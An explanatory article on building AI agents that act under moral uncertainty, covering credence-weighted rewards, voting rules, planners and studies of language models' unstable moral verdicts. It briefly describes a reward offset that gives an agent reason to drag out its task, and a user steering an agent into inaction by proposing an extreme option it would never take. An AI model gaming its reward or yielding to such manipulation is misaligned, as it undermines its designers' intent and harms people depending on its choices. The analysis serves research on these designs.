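| Ranked-choice voting, in the same model | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting, Nash bargaining or the moral marketplace, in the same model | A mixture of causes |
| MEC, in the Donor Compass example | Biosecurity |
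| Shares in proportion to credence, in the Donor Compass example | Global health, with a fifth for biosecurity |

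## How have AI researchers built agents that weigh several moral theories?

A donor can look at the budgets that different scales produce and reconsider, but a machine that acts on its own follows the scale its designers gave it, even if they didn't realize they were choosing one.

In reinforcement learning, designers write a reward function that scores each step a machine takes. The machine learns by trial and error a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* that designers could build MEC into such a machine by making the reward a credence-weighted sum of the theories' scores.

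Their simplest test is a trolley problem. A trolley is heading for X people, and the machine can divert it onto a track with one person. Utilitarianism scores diverting the trolley at −1 and doing nothing at −X. Deontology, which here counts only the harm that the machine causes, scores them −1 and 0. If the credences are even and we multiply the deontological scores by k, diverting the trolley is better when

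X − 1 > k

With five people on the track, a machine trained with k = 1 should learn to divert the trolley, and one trained with k = 10 should learn to do nothing. Multiplying the whole reward by ten would not change either policy.

Adding a constant to all of a theory's scores makes no difference in a single choice, but it can affect behavior over a longer task because the reward function adds the constant at every step. Suppose a theory scores a lie at −1 and any other step at 0. If the designers use 0 and 1 instead, the machine earns a point for every honest step, which gives it a reason to make its task last as long as possible.

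### Bogosian's procedure

In 2017, Bogosian proposed that designers respond to disagreement among moral philosophers by making machines uncertain about morality. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, later implemented the procedure, which has four steps:

1. Merge the theories that share a scale into one theory, using the credence-weighted average of their scores and the sum of their credences.
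2. Give each option a Borda score on any theory that only ranks options.
3. Divide each theory's scores by their standard deviation.
4. Weight the results by credence and add them up.

Bogosian wanted to calculate the standard deviation over a representative set of actions, so that a choice could count as trivial on one theory and important on another. Takeshita and colleagues found it difficult to select such a set and used only the actions under comparison. Their rule is therefore narrow and ignores the stakes when there are only two actions. Because they also gave their three theories equal credence, the system chooses between two actions by majority vote.

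The researchers produced the scores with language models they had trained on examples of utilitarian, deontological and virtue-based judgements. For deontology, the score was the model's probability that an action was permissible. This measures the model's confidence rather than how wrong the action is, so a murder and a broken lunch date could both score close to zero if the model was sure that both were wrong.

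### Nash voting and variance voting

Ecoffet and Lehman doubted that utilitarianism and deontology have a common scale. They tested two rules meant to give each theory influence in proportion to its credence, whatever its units. Their agents learned in small grid worlds. A trolley moved one square at a time, and the agent could walk to a switch or, in some versions, push a large man onto the track.

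Under the first rule, Nash voting, each theory has a budget of votes to cast for or against actions, and the action with the highest credence-weighted vote total wins. The theories learn to vote by competing with each other. They can't make binding deals, unlike the representatives in Nash bargaining.

In the simple trolley problem, the theory with more credence always won, however many people were in danger. Saving votes had no benefit, so each theory cast all of its votes. When the agent faced two trolley problems with one allotment of votes for both, and didn't know the stakes of the second, its choice in the first depended somewhat on how many people were in danger there.

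Nash voting also failed to find compromises. In another test, the agent had three options:

| | Push the man | Divert the trolley towards two people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

If X is large, diverting the trolley is a close second choice under both utilitarianism and deontology. But Nash voting almost always chose one of the other options, depending on which theory had more credence. The agent occasionally diverted the trolley when Ecoffet and Lehman trained each theory without information about which opponent it faced.

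Their other rule, variance voting, doesn't allow tactical voting. For each theory, the agent learns the total score to expect from taking a given action and then following the compromise policy. It can't assume that later actions will be the ones the theory favors, because that would make the estimate too optimistic. The agent then divides each theory's expected scores by their standard deviation, weights them by its credence in the theory, and adds them up across theories.

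With this rule, the agent can choose the compromise. If X is 10 and we treat the problem as a single choice, the standard deviations are about 4.03 for utilitarianism and 1.70 for deontology, so the agent diverts the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is between about 23% and 88%.

Variance voting failed a different test, in which the agent could also trigger a "doomsday" event that scored −300 on utilitarianism and −10 on deontology. Neither theory favoured this option and the agent never chose it, but adding it often made the agent do nothing instead of diverting the trolley.

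A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the number of people on the track is equally likely to be any number from one to ten, and ignore the steps the agent spends walking. Without the doomsday option, the standard deviations are about 2.67 and 0.5, so k is about 5.3. With equal credences, the agent diverts the trolley if at least seven people are on the track. With the doomsday option, the standard deviations are about 140 and 4.5, so k is about 31 and the agent never diverts the trolley.

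Designers could remove the doomsday option because it is the worst under both theories, but Ecoffet and Lehman see no obvious way to extend this fix to harder cases. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no deterministic voting rule can both respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant options, unless one voter always decides. Variance voting respects unanimity, while Nash voting was immune to the doomsday option but probably doesn't always respect unanimity.

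The scale in variance voting also depends on the agent's behaviour, because the variance is an average over the situations the agent gets into. A new policy can lead to new situations, which change the scale and can then change the policy again. Ecoffet and Lehman give an example in which this process never settles.

### A planner that counts objections

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that does not put moral theories on a common scale. The planner considers every sequence of events that a plan could lead to, and checks whether someone looking back could reasonably object to the plan. Under a given theory, an objection counts only if another plan could have turned out better and also had better prospects at the start, so nobody can object to a sensible gamble just because it failed.

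For each plan, the planner multiplies the probability of each sequence by the number of objections to it and adds up the results. Kolker and colleagues call this total the plan's non-acceptability, and the planner chooses the plan with the lowest total.

Their example is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. A delivery will arrive in two hours. If Hal waits, he has a 60% chance of dying in each hour, or 84% overall. If he steals, there is a 60% chance that both survive, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies and a 10% chance that both die. If each death is scored at −10, the expected utility is −5 for stealing and −8.4 for waiting.

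Suppose these are the only two plans. Under utilitarianism, someone could object whenever Hal waits and dies, because stealing had better prospects and might have saved both people. The non-acceptability is 0.84 for waiting and 0 for stealing. If we add an absolute ban on stealing and rank it equally with utilitarianism, someone could also object to every outcome of stealing. Stealing then has a non-acceptability of at least 1, so Hal should wait.

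These totals don't depend on a scale factor. Multiplying all the utilitarian scores by 1,000 doesn't change which outcomes and plans are better, so the objections stay the same. But this also means that the stakes don't matter. If a thousand people shared Hal's fate and another thousand shared Carla's, Hal should still wait.

Designers can also rank one theory above another. If a plan is better under the higher theory, its faults under the lower theory then don't count against it. This is like giving the higher theory an infinite scale factor.

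Kolker and colleagues tested the planner on a longer version of the story, with a delivery after 200 minutes and a chance that someone catches Hal. They treated concern for Hal and concern for Carla as separate theories:

| Theories | Plan chosen | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal and Carla ranked equally | Steal | 0.109 |
| Hal ranked first | Steal | 0 |
| Carla ranked first | Wait | 0 |
| Hal, Carla and a ban on stealing ranked equally | Steal | 0.237 |

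The ban doesn't prevent the theft here because it counts only against outcomes in which Hal steals, and he may die or get caught before he can. The planner ran in less than a tenth of a second, but Kolker and colleagues expect the time to grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

### Adjusting credences to the situation

In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) keep MEC but adjust the credences to the situation. They return to the firefighting robot, now in a burning hospital in a blockaded country. The robot can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin. The insulin could save many people if the blockade continues, but the robot lacks the computing power to make a reliable prediction.

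The robot starts with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. Szabo and Modgil rate the utilitarian score for the left room 0.1 for reliability, and all the other scores 1. For each room, one of their rules takes the lower of each theory's credence and the reliability of its score, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This gives credences of 0.2 in utilitarianism and 0.8 in deontology for the left room, while those for the right room stay the same.

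| | Left room: credence | Left room: score | Right room: credence | Right room: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Deontology | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 3 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 0.2 | | 1.2 |

The robot saves the patient, but it would have done so by 1.2 to 0.6 even without the adjustment. This result depends on the deontological score of 3. If we replace that score with d, the adjustment changes the robot's choice only when d is between 0.5 and 1.5. Szabo and Modgil don't explain how to assign these scores, so their method still needs a scale factor.

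They also prove that adjusting credences separately for each option can lead an agent to choose an option that is worse on every theory. In their example, the left room scores 1 and the right room 0 on one form of utilitarianism, and they score 4 and 3 on another. The adjusted credences in the two theories are 0.6 and 0.4 for the left room, and about 0.13 and 0.87 for the right. The expected scores are then 2.2 for the left room and 2.61 for the right, so the agent chooses the room on the right.

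Szabo and Modgil don't consider this a flaw. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups reverses when the groups are combined. At the University of California, Berkeley, for example, most of the largest departments admitted women at a higher rate than men, but the university as a whole admitted men at a higher rate because more women applied to the most selective departments.

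The comparison is misleading because an admission rate of zero has a definite meaning, whereas a theory's zero point is arbitrary. We can subtract 3 from both of the second theory's scores, making them 1 and 0, without changing its verdicts. The left room then has an expected score of 1 and the right room has 0, so the reversal disappears. Adding a constant to a theory's scores normally doesn't affect how MEC ranks the options, but it can when the credences differ between options.

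### How stable are language models' moral judgements?

A language model has no table of theories, credences and scores, so if it trades one moral consideration off against another, the exchange rate is implicit in its answers. Researchers can still test whether those answers change when the moral question stays the same.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They asked four models who was at fault, then altered the stories or the instructions and asked again. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, all of which are now old.

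| Change | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Trivial edits to the story | 7.5% |
| A short addition meant to shift the blame | 10.8% |
| Retelling the story from another point of view | 24.3% |
| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Moving the instructions to the system message | 22.5% |
| Giving no instructions, only the story | 55.0% |

Even with identical prompts, the models gave inconsistent verdicts on 4% to 13% of the stories over three runs, so the effect of trivial edits may just be noise. The last figure is also uncertain, because another model sorted the free-form answers into categories, and two human annotators agreed on only 66% of a sample. The effects of changing the point of view or the order of the answer are harder to dismiss. Models that reason at length before answering were also unstable, changing 19.4% of their verdicts.

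Many of these verdict changes came in close cases. When the story was altered, verdicts that nobody was at fault changed 54% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that only the other person was at fault. In a close case, a small shift in how a model weighs two considerations can reverse the verdict, so these results don't show that its priorities change completely. But they suggest that developers can't infer a stable exchange rate from a model's answers to one version of a question.

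Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, studied whether models express indecision. They asked models which of two patients should receive a kidney, based on the patients' age, drinking habits and number of dependants. Earlier researchers had put the same choices to people, who went against the majority's choice 17.3% of the time, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% for the models. When the models were also given the option of flipping a coin, they rarely took it, and different wordings such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" made little difference.

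The models may still be weighing competing moral views. Under MEC, an agent with 60% credence in one theory and 40% in another should choose the same patient every time, unless the options are exactly tied. Disagreement among many people also differs from uncertainty in one person. The results are more troubling for anyone who wants a model's answers to reflect the range of reasonable views, because a string of confident recommendations hides the disagreement.

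In a related test, some models seemed to make no trade-offs. Both DeepSeek models always favoured the younger patient, regardless of that patient's drinking or history of cancer. People also generally favoured the younger patient, but sometimes chose the older one if the younger drank heavily and had had cancer.

Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. The models became better at predicting people's choices and began to choose the coin flip. But more than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a definite choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had wanted to flip a coin.

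### What do developers tell their models?

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its model Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. It suggests that Claude can try to have "calibrated uncertainty across ethical and metaethical positions" instead of choosing a fixed ethical framework. The blogger rickmossart, in *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an 'Ongoing Inquiry'*, would have liked firmer guidance. Anthropic also says it wants Claude to use good judgement in real decisions where there is moral uncertainty and disagreement.

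Calibration is a standard for credences. Someone is well calibrated if about 70% of the claims they believe with 70% confidence are true. But calibration doesn't give Claude a way to compare the wrong of a broken promise on one theory with the harm of a lost benefit on another.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) combines a chain of command, which governs how a model should prioritise conflicting instructions, with "red-line principles" about human safety and human rights. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI also encourages its models to answer politically or culturally sensitive questions thoughtfully, without promoting an agenda.

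A strict limit can stop a high-stakes theory from justifying something terrible, whatever the scale factor, but it doesn't help a model choose between options within the limit. Even-handed answers are useful when a person will make the final decision, but an agent that has to spend a budget or allocate a hospital bed must choose one option.

### Who sets the numbers?

Ecoffet and Lehman suggest taking credences from the designer's own beliefs or from a survey of the people affected. They show how to train an agent across a wide range of credences, so that designers can change the credences later without retraining. Takeshita and colleagues justify their equal credences with a survey in which 32% of philosophers supported consequentialism, 31% deontology and 37% virtue ethics. Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus, in *Computer Says I Don’t Know* (2021), use a statistical model that divides society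 into a few classes with distinct moral preferences. Kolker and colleagues leave the choice of theories to owners, regulators or affected individuals, who must approve a system before its release.

Developers have considerable influence over language models. Rozenshtein (2026), in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, notes that Claude's constitution gives final authority to Anthropic's "legitimate decision-making processes" and places the businesses that use Claude above individual users.

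A survey of how many people support a theory doesn't measure the probability that the theory is true. But if an agent's credences are really vote shares, the case for giving theories equal say is stronger, because people, unlike theories, can be treated unfairly. A theory's supporters may reasonably object if their opponents get more influence just by using larger numbers.

The scale problem also arises when software learns values from people's choices. Szabo and Modgil describe a process in which people judge simulated dilemmas, software infers a reward function for each person, and designers combine the functions. Preferences alone don't determine each function's unit, so many statistical methods set it by how consistently the person chooses. Under a standard logistic model, the inferred reward gap between two options is about 4.6 times as large for someone who picks one of them 99% of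 the time as for someone who picks it 73% of the time. A decisive person would then have more influence on the combined function than a hesitant one, even without caring more about the result.

Ecoffet and Lehman also suggest inferring a common scale from experts' advice about what an agent should do. In the simple trolley case, if experts tell an agent with equal credences to divert the trolley to save six people but not five, k must be between 4 and 5. This method assumes that the experts follow MEC, and it doesn't show that their exchange rate is correct.

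Users need to know k as well as the credences to predict what the agent will do, so publishing only the credences would help them very little. If the agent uses variance voting, they also need to know which options and situations it uses to measure the variance.

Someone who wants to influence the result may also supply those options. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* warns that people could exploit a rule that requires an agent to list its possible actions. In the trolley case, adding the doomsday option raised k from about 5 to 31, so a user who wanted the agent to do nothing could get that result by suggesting an outrageous action it would never take. Designers can prevent this by fixing the scale before the agent sees any list of options, but they then have to choose which options to base the scale on.

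### Asking people or waiting

Another suggestion in the same comment thread is that an agent could give each theory a share of the resources now and leave most of the negotiation until people understand the problem better. We would then judge a method by how well it works in the meantime, not by how elegant it is.

Keeping humanity's options open is sensible for money that can wait, but it doesn't help with decisions that can't, such as a trolley case or who should receive a donated kidney. It also isn't neutral between moral theories, because it requires preventing extinction, and a negative utilitarian may believe that this risks a future worse than none.

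When a choice is urgent, an agent can at least check whether the choice depends on the scale factor. Suppose its designers think that any k from 1 to 20 is defensible in the simple trolley case. At even credences, the agent can divert the trolley if there are 22 or more people on the track and do nothing if there is only one. For numbers in between, it can ask a person, who may know no more about the correct value of k but can take responsibility for the choice and explain it to others.

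If there is no time to ask, the agent needs a default. If the default is to do nothing, which may seem cautious, the agent would let as many as 21 people die to avoid harming one, just as if its designers had set k at 20.
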